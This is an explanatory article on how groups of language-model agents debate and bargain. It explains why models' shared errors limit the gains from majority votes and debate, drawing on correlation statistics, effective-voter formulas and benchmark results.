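# Shared errors and fragile tactics when language-model agents debate and bargain

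## How language-model agents debate and bargain

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is such a model with a role, a goal and the ability to exchange messages or take actions over several turns. Researchers and companies increasingly put agents in groups. Some groups discuss a question until they settle on an answer, and others negotiate, with one agent buying and another selling. Often every agent in a group runs on the same model.

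Discussion can lead agents to agree on a wrong answer even when one of them started with the right one. Suppose Courtney says that 48 people came to a concert, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. Three agents separately work out how many came if Kelly is right. The answer is 40, because 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. One agent gets 40, but the other two take 20% off 48 and get 38.4. They then read each other's work. The agent with 40 sees that the other two disagree with it and switches to their answer, and all three round 38.4 down to 38.

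Apart from the third agent, which is hypothetical, this example comes from a transcript in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). One agent started at 40 and the other at 38.4. In the second round, the agent with 40 wrote that the other's method was incorrect, then used the same method itself a few lines later. By the third round, both had rounded the answer to 38, although a fractional number of people is a fairly good sign of a mistake. *DREAM* (2026) has a similar exchange about a puzzle with a line of sparrows. One agent wrongly placed a sparrow called Elsa at the end of the line, a second agent reasoned from there, and the group settled on Elsa.

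Suppose a seller's agent lists a second-hand folding bicycle at $95 and the buyer's agent offers $65. The seller's agent comes down to $85, the buyer's goes up to $75, and they close at $80. Whether $80 is a good result depends on what each owner would have accepted, which neither agent could see. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that agents handled a deal for a folding bicycle in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long office marketplace.

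### Debate and deliberation

Multi-agent debate in its standard form has four steps:

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, along with its own earlier response.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The agents' last answers go to a vote, and the most common one becomes the group's answer.

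Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the revision step as

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\left(P_{\text{debate}}\left(q,\ \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i},\ g_i^{t-1}\right)\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $g_i^t$ is agent $i$'s response in round $t$, $l_i$ is the model behind that agent, and $P_{\text{debate}}$ is the wording that presents the other agents' answers and asks for an update. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples its response, so the same input can produce different outputs, which is why copies of one model can disagree. All agents update at the same time, each from the previous round's responses. Three agents with two rounds of revision write nine responses where a single agent would write one, so a fair test must compare debate with other uses of the same amount of computation.

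The wording of the prompt affects debates a good deal. Du and colleagues compared two versions. One asked agents to update their answers "based off" the other agents' opinions, and the other asked them to use those opinions as additional advice. The second made agents keep their own answers for longer, and debates took more rounds but ended in better answers. Du and colleagues also described the agents as generally rather agreeable, and guessed that training on human feedback was part of the reason.

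*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares the fully connected version above with a sparse version, where each agent sees only some of the others' responses, and a centralized version, where a single agent collects the responses and writes the update. The word "debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In the procedure described here, the debaters decide the outcome themselves.

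Agents can use the same steps to deliberate about questions that have no reference answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a model 2,400 questions, including 700 of this kind. Examples are whether legislators should face strict term limits, and whether a school should group pupils by ability from age 11 when this raises average results but widens the gap between top and bottom. Researchers can count how often agents change position on these questions after reading their peers, but cannot call the change a correction or a mistake. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) handles survey statements in a similar way. A judge rates on a four-step scale how far each reply agrees with the peer's central position, ignoring politeness. Full agreement at the end of such a discussion shows that the agents influence one another, but shows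 little else.

### Why several agents should beat one

Du and colleagues started from how people check their own work. Someone who finds the area of a triangle by two methods becomes more confident if the answers match and rechecks both if they don't. Likewise, a biographer trusts a date that several sources share. Copies of a language model could serve as those methods or sources, because they tend to give different answers where the model is unsure.

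There is also a purely statistical reason, which needs no discussion at all. The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that each agent is right with probability 0.7 and that one agent's mistakes tell you nothing about another's. A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

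So three agents that are each right 70% of the time are right 78.4% of the time as a group. For five agents, the chances of five, four and three correct answers add up to

$$0.7^5 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.837$$

or 83.7%. Eleven agents reach about 92%. Wrong unanimity, where every agent gives the same incorrect answer, would be rare: all three agents fail together only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time, and even then they might give different wrong answers.

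This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agents' errors are independent. If three agents were always right or wrong together, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent, and agents that share a model can be expected to share errors. The second is that each agent does better than chance, which for a yes-or-no question means being right more than 50% of the time. When agents do worse than that, voting lowers accuracy. With independent agents that are each right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Agents must beat chance on the particular question they are voting on, which a good average test score does not guarantee.

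When a question has more than two possible answers, the second condition gets easier to meet. Choi and colleagues proved that voting still works if the correct answer is merely the most likely one, even at well under 50%. Write $K$ for the number of options, $N$ for the number of agents, and $\Delta$ for the gap in probability between the correct answer and the runner-up. If $N > K/\Delta^2$, the vote picks the correct answer with probability at least

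$$1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\ -\ 1\right)^2}$$

The probability that a plurality vote picks the correct answer approaches 1 as the group grows. If there are four options, and each agent picks the correct one 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, the bound applies only above 100 agents, far more than the three to five in a typical debate. Choi and colleagues give a separate result for small groups. For three agents, with ties broken at random, a direct calculation gives 44.8%, slightly better than a single agent's 40%.

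The final vote in a debate relies on the agents answering independently, but they lose that independence by reading one another's answers in earlier rounds. Discussion therefore has to correct enough mistakes to make up for that loss. Unlike a vote alone, it can lead to the right answer even when every agent starts out wrong. Du and colleagues found cases where this happened because the agents noticed flaws in one another's reasoning.

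Their overall results seemed to favor debate. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023, through two rounds of debate. In the table, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the biographies task asked for facts about well-known computer scientists.

| Task (percent correct) | One agent | Majority vote of three | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
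| Grade-school maths | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | not measured | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | not measured | 73.8 |

The arithmetic gain over voting is large, but the four-point gain in grade-school maths could easily be noise, since it is about the size of the error margins (3.9 points for voting and 3.5 for debate, on 100 problems). MMLU and the biographies have no voting result for comparison, so the improvement over a single agent might come from using three agents rather than from debate. Du and colleagues also reported that debates usually converged on one answer, which was sometimes wrong, and that the agents confidently affirmed it anyway.

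### Bargaining

Most experiments on bargaining use alternating offers. One agent names a price, and the other either accepts it or names another, until somebody accepts or the turns run out. Each agent knows its own side's situation but has to guess the other's. In the buy-sell game of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), for example, the price is a whole number, valuations are private unless an agent discloses them, and both sides get zero if time runs out. Agents can also send free-form text with their offers, but usually only a formal offer can lead to a deal. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace where every agent both buys and sells, agents can search, look at listings and send messages, but a purchase has to start with a formal offer at a stated price.

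A few terms from economics make it possible to judge the result. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still rather deal than walk away. If the bicycle cost the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer, those are their reservation prices, and any price in between leaves both better off. The surplus is the total gain available from a deal, here $100 − $60 = $40. At a price $P$ the seller gains $P - 60$ and the buyer gains $100 - P$, so the price divides the surplus without changing its size. At $80 each side gets $20. At $65 the seller gets $5 and the buyer gets $35, and both should still take the deal.

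The outside option is what a party gets if there is no deal. Negotiation researchers call it the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". If a second buyer firmly offers $75, the seller should refuse anything lower, so the reservation price rises from $60 to $75 and only $25 of gain is left for the seller and the first buyer to divide. If the first buyer valued the bicycle at only $50, no price would suit both sides and the right outcome would be no deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) deliberately includes such cases, with reservation prices that the agents cannot see. An agent that always closes would have a perfect agreement rate but would lose its owner money.

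When agents bargain only over price, every dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer. When they bargain over several issues, both can gain, because they may value the issues differently. Suppose home delivery is worth $25 to the buyer and costs the seller $10. Adding it raises the surplus from $40 to $55. At a price of $97 with delivery, the seller gains $27 and the buyer $28, up from $20 each without it. Agents that only push on price, however hard, will miss this deal, because finding it requires working out what the other side cares about.

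Researchers built negotiation tasks for machines before the current language models. He et al. (2018) worked on dialogues between buyers and sellers, and Chawla et al. (2021) published a collection of negotiations over campsite supplies. Fu et al. (2023) had language models play buyer and seller against each other and improve using feedback from an AI critic. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia et al. (2024) set GPT and Claude models of the time against one another in games of splitting money, swapping goods and agreeing on a price.

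Newer models almost always reach a deal, so studies now focus on how good a deal they get. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each run a simulated shop for a year and bargain with suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 completed honest negotiations ended without agreement. The share of the bargaining range that a model kept for itself varied from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. Accepting the supplier's first quote would have scored 0.50, so Kimi K2.6 gained only about a tenth of the range by haggling.

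### What counts as robust

A debate or negotiation is robust if its outcome holds up when a peer errs, when the counterpart (the other party in a negotiation) changes tactics, or when the information changes. A good average score under one set of conditions does not establish robustness. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, three agents running on the model GLM-4.7-Flash debated 114 ethics questions. Giving one of them a false fact lowered the group's accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, to 71.9%.

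Averages can also hide fragility. *E-Commerce Bench* has suppliers with six styles of behaviour. The average share of the bargaining range that models won differed by only 0.051 between styles, compared with 0.204 between models. But a model's rank could move by as much as 13 places out of 18 depending on the supplier's style, so an agent chosen for its record with one style might do worse with another.

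A robust outcome can still change for good reasons. An agent that reads a better argument should change its answer, and a seller's agent that hears of a second buyer should ask for more. The failures to look for are an agent abandoning a correct answer because of a bad argument, a negotiation collapsing when both sides could still gain from a deal, and an agent accepting a price worse than its owner's reservation price. Tests of single agents will miss many of these. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents which are each safe alone can still form an unsafe group. The causes they list include agents on similar models failing on the same inputs and agents reinforcing errors they were supposed to catch in one another's work.

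## Errors the agents share before they talk

Language models tend to fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers, even when each answers alone, as agents do at the start of a debate. A group can therefore agree on a mistake before its discussion begins, and talking then makes the agents less independent.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards. The one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had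 71 models answering 14,042.

Every question on Helm has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Some matching above chance would be expected, because a well-written exam question has a tempting wrong answer, and any two test-takers who don't know the right one will tend to choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The reason for a match makes no difference to a vote, since the agents back the same wrong option either way.

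In their third dataset, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions across 1,800 pairings. There was no answer key, so the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand and checked whether the models strayed from those ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Some of that correlation probably comes from the human ratings, because an odd rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

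More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, the regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, less than a shared company (nearly 7) or a shared base architecture (nearly 8). Part of the accuracy effect may be selection, since the questions that strong models get wrong are likely to include a larger share of tricky and badly written ones. Even so, picking the strongest model from each company does not produce independent errors.

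Newer models show the same pattern on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 made the same wrong choice as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. After adjusting for each model's preference for certain answer letters, chance would produce matches on 31%, 38% and 27% of these shared misses, respectively. The samples are tiny, and the Opus result could be luck (p = 0.07). All four models missed six of the 46 questions.

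Consistent answers from a single model are also weak evidence that the answer is correct. In the main part of the audit, 18 people on a graduate course asked GPT-4.1 GPQA questions, 50 times each. In 77% of the resulting sets of answers, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer in those sets was wrong 48% of the time.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905.

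The vote beat the average model, which scored about 0.75. But 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, so most of the gain expected from Condorcet's argument did not appear. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7\%$ of the questions.

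### How many independent voters a group is worth

Suppose that each of $N$ agents is right with probability $p$, and write $\rho$ for the correlation between any two agents' correctness. It is 0 when one agent's success tells you nothing about another's, and 1 when the two are always right and wrong together. The share of agents that are right varies from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share as

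$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right)$$

With independent agents, the variance would be $p(1-p)/N$. The effective number of voters is the number of independent agents that would produce the same variance as the real group:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Adding agents raises this number, but only towards a limit. Dividing top and bottom by $N$ gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho}$$

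As $N$ grows, $1/N$ goes to zero and the expression approaches $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.4, a thousand agents count for less than 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ independent voters, compared with 1.96 for five judges. Adding more similar models could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

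The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation where each model kept its own error rates but failed independently, the panel scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. The panel was unanimous on 319 questions in total, so 9.1% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

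Changing the prompt or the order of the labels barely changed these figures, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. People do better by the same measure, but Kohli estimated that ten human labels per question were still equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters across three such datasets.

The limit also holds for larger panels. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on similar tasks and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. In the most extreme case, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made trading calls on the same stocks and dates. Their errors correlated at 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

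The effective number measures how much independence a group has lost. It is not the probability that a majority is right, and nobody can calculate that probability from it without knowing more about how the errors fall. Suppose that on 20% of questions every agent gives the same wrong answer, and that on the rest each agent is independently right with probability 0.875. One agent scores $0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.70$. For a majority of three, the score is

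$$0.8 \times \left(0.875^3 + 3 \times 0.875^2 \times 0.125\right) \approx 0.77$$

Five agents score about 0.79. Adding more cannot raise the score above 0.80, because no agent votes for the right answer on the other 20% of questions.

The correlation between agents in this example is 0.583. In a second example, with yes-or-no questions, all agents are right on 57.6% of the questions, and on the rest, the hard ones, each agent is independently right with probability 0.292. One agent still scores 0.70 and the correlation is still 0.583, so the effective number of voters at each group size is the same as in the first example. But here voting lowers accuracy, because most agents are usually wrong on the hard questions.

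| Agents | Effective number of voters (both correlated cases) | Vote if errors are independent | Vote if all fail on the same 20% | Vote if most usually fail on the same 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The pattern with a ceiling of 0.80 is a case of a mathematical model in Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which argues for measuring $\beta$, the share of questions on which every model fails. Neither a vote nor a router (a program that picks which model should answer each question) can score above $1 - \beta$, because both can only choose among answers that some model gave. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs do not determine $\beta$ once there are three or more models. The ceiling does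 not apply to a discussion, where agents can revise their answers.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition maths problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, so $\beta$, the share of problems that every model failed, was 0.052. The best single model scored 0.836, well below the ceiling of 0.948. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2% of problems. With so few failures, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

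$\beta$ depends heavily on the form of the question. On GPQA, which gives four options per question, the models never all missed the same question. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, which a panel of five models graded. All the models failed on the same 10. When dozens of models choose from listed options, at least one will usually guess right, and the 98.4% in the Colombian study has the same problem. Agents in practical use mostly write their own answers, so multiple-choice tests probably make joint failure look rarer than it is.

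### Where the shared errors come from

The usual explanation for shared errors is common training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists three possible causes: the models learned from much of the same public internet text, their developers tuned them on human feedback in similar ways, and they have similar architectures. Comparing finished models can't show which of these causes are responsible. The correlation also overstates the problem, because two forecasters who both say 60% make the same error however the event turns out. None of the studies discussed here tested the training-data explanation by training models on different data to see whether their errors would be less correlated.

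The effect of a shared developer is easier to check, because researchers can compare pairs of models from the same company with pairs from different companies. The differences are small. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models, against an average of 0.389 for models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, that comparison also counted agreement on right answers, so accurate models would have looked alike even if they made different mistakes.

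Some shared errors come from the test questions rather than the models. Among the ten questions that the most models got wrong, Manrique and colleagues found two that depended on a government resolution the prompt did not include and one about a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Ding found a GPQA question that all four models answered D, although the official answer is B. Questions like these are concentrated among the ones that every model fails. If a few of Chen's 17 maths problems had a wrong answer key, the true ceiling would be noticeably higher.

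Flawed questions explain much less of the ordinary correlation between models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and compared how far each was off on each question. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.827 on average, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports similar evidence. The outputs of two models had an error correlation of 0.28 on a curated set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the noisiest of the five datasets. If mislabelled items were the main cause, the correlation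 should have been higher on TruthfulQA.

Multiple-choice tests add another problem, because models prefer some answer letters to others. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The model chose D about 16% of the time, regardless of where the right answer was. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked across 24 models for sets of questions that they tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. The largest pattern was a preference among letters, and it came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preferences can't be the main cause of shared failure, though, because Kohli's result held when the labels were reversed, and Chen saw more joint failures after removing the options.

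The remaining possible source of shared error is the questions themselves. Some are hard for everybody, so Kohli sorted them by how much the human annotators disagreed. This measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's real score and the score it would have if its members' errors were independent, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. But it would miss questions that are easy for people and hard for language models. In the study of small models, errors depended heavily on the question. When one model gave several answers to a question, their deviations from its average answer were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032). The answers are therefore close to independent draws around a wrong value, and other models' answers centre on values that are wrong in the same direction, so drawing more answers doesn't remove the error.

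### How far mixing models helps

The obvious remedy is to build a group from different developers' models. Gorbett and colleagues worked out what that can achieve for two models that check the same claims. Say that the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors. The left-hand term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, so lowering the correlation shrinks only the right-hand term. If both models accept 20% of false claims and $\rho$ is 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8%. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the less correlated models each accept 22% of false claims, they jointly accept 9.3%.

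Their measurements look much like this. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and joint acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of specific models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

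Votes across mixed models face the same trade-off. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower on a mix of easier tests and 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, did the same with up to 30 models on three tests. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA, and 0.61% on MuSiQue, which asks questions that require combining several documents. In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. But on MMLU-Pro, the two weaker members outvoted a correct best member 2.7 times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

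That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because it picks the best member after seeing the results. When Kim's audit chose the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the vote still won in only about 16%, 13% and 3% of trios. Someone who can't tell which model is best might reasonably prefer a vote, which beat the average model in the Colombian study.

Mixing different models seems to help when they are about equally good. Using six models of similar accuracy, Chen compared three answers from different models with three from the single best one. Errors correlated at 0.42 between models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average, and between 1 and 5 points higher depending on how Chen split the samples. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors correlated at 0.59, the advantage was 2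 points and could have been due to chance.

Simple rules for choosing a varied group do not work well. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's effective number of voters fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges fail on the same hard questions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving copies of one model different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not help with competition maths. Li and colleagues had more success by looking at the judges' errors directly. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of the variety in its errors rose by 25% to 56%. This method requires a set of questions with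 known answers, to identify the models' errors before choosing the panel.

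## Whether debate improves on a simple vote

A multi-agent debate ends in a vote, so a good final score doesn't show that the discussion helped. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers, and the simple vote usually did about as well or better. In their mathematical model, reading other agents' answers doesn't change an agent's average chance of being right. Debate can still beat a simple vote when one of the model's assumptions fails, mainly when agents respond more to good reasoning than to bad.

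### A model in which debate is neutral

In the model, each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer. Write $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ for the weight that agent $i$ puts on option $k$ in round $t$, and let option 1 be correct. The agent's belief in the correct answer is that option's share of the total weight:

$$p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}$$

To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to one) and then draws an option using those probabilities. Over both draws, each option comes up as often as its share of the weight, so $p_{i,t}$ is also the agent's chance of answering correctly. After reading its peers, the agent adds 1 to an option's weight for every answer that backs it:

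$$\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)} = \alpha_{i,t-1}^{(k)} + c_{i,t}^{(k)}$$

Here $c_{i,t}^{(k)}$ is the number of answers for option $k$ among those the agent reads.

The first theorem is the voting result given earlier: without discussion, the vote approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that the correct option has the largest share. For $N$ independent agents that are each right with probability $p > 1/2$, Choi and colleagues also give a bound that holds at any group size:

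$$\Pr(\text{the vote is correct}) \ \ge\ 1 - e^{-2N(p - 1/2)^2}$$

The bound is loose for small groups. For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees only 33% accuracy, but their vote is right 84% of the time.

The second theorem is about debate. Suppose that the agents whose answers agent $i$ reads have, on average, the same belief as agent $i$. This holds when identical agents all read one another. Then

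$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}\right] = p_{i,t-1}$$

In words, the expected belief after the next round equals the current belief. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

For example, take an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that its belief is 3/5 = 0.6. It reads one peer, which is right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the weights become 4 and 2 and the belief rises to 4/6. If the peer is wrong, they become 3 and 3 and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

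$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{6} = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$$

Adding more peers does not change the expected share of weight on the right option. If an agent with total weight $S$ reads $n$ answers, its expected weight on the right option is $pS + np$ out of a total of $S + n$, which is still a share of $p$.

Agents who read the same messages also become more likely to be right or wrong together, which can make their vote less accurate even when each agent is as accurate as before. Suppose five agents start with weights of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, and each adds all five answers, including its own, to its weights. They all end up with the same belief. If four of the five answers were right, every agent's belief in the right answer moves to 7/10, and if only one was right, it moves to 4/10. Each agent is still right 60% of the time overall, but the correlation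 between any two agents' correctness rises from 0 to 0.05. A vote before the discussion would be right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round only 66.7%. With starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the new answers change beliefs more, so the correlation rises to 0.14 and the vote's accuracy falls to 64.6%.

### Debate against voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on arithmetic, grade-school maths, medicine, formal logic, two sets of everyday reasoning questions, and picking the better of two chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy across these seven tests.

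| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.7377 | 0.6929 |
| Debate, three rounds | 0.7112 | 0.6788 |
| Debate, five rounds | 0.7050 | 0.6761 |
| Vote without debate | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |

For both models, the vote beat debate while using a third as many responses as even the two-round debate. For Qwen, five rounds of debate did worse than a single agent. Both are small models from 2024.

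The vote's higher average for Qwen comes largely from one arithmetic test. On its 100 questions, the vote scored 0.99 and the two-round debate scored 0.76, below a single agent's 0.81. Without arithmetic, the two methods score about the same, at 0.732 for the vote and 0.734 for debate. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points without arithmetic.

Under the martingale model, the agents' average accuracy before the final vote should stay flat from round to round. It roughly did on most tests. Qwen's average on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, went from 79.0% after the first round to 78.7% after the fifth, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The model also doesn't predict a larger drop in arithmetic after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the questions right, but the five agents averaged 54% after one round of debate and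 then stayed near 49%. Choi and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens (pieces of words), so some revised answers may have been cut off.

How the agents' answers are extracted can reverse the result. When Choi and colleagues scored grade-school maths using Du and colleagues' method, debate beat the vote by 0.753 to 0.670. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 0.940 to 0.887. Some of debate's early lead over voting may have come from answers that the scoring program misread.

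The gap between debate and a simple vote was smaller with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 0.943 on grade-school maths and two-round debate scored 0.940. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within about a point of the vote on all four tests. Debate made little difference to the scores there, despite the extra computation.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make the updates favour correct answers. In one version, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to 0.829 after five rounds, but it requires knowing the right answers in advance. In two practical versions, agents either kept an answer that matched the majority's or adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These reached 0.752 and 0.758, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote. This makes sense, since an agent that follows the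 majority will mostly repeat the majority's mistakes.

### When agents respond to reasons

The martingale model assumes that agents count one another's answers and ignore the reasoning. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, drop that assumption. In their model, an agent tries to work out which interpretation $\theta$ of the question $x$ is correct, and treats each peer's response $z_j$ as evidence:

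$$\Pr(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n)\ \propto\ \Pr(\theta)\,\Pr(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} \Pr(z_j \mid \theta)$$

They prove that debate is then more likely to reach the right answer than a vote on the first responses, given five assumptions. The correct interpretation must be the one most likely to produce the right answer, and the question must fit it better than any other interpretation. No agent may rule out an interpretation entirely. The responses must be independent once the interpretation is fixed. Finally, at least one first response must fit the correct interpretation better than it fits any other interpretation.

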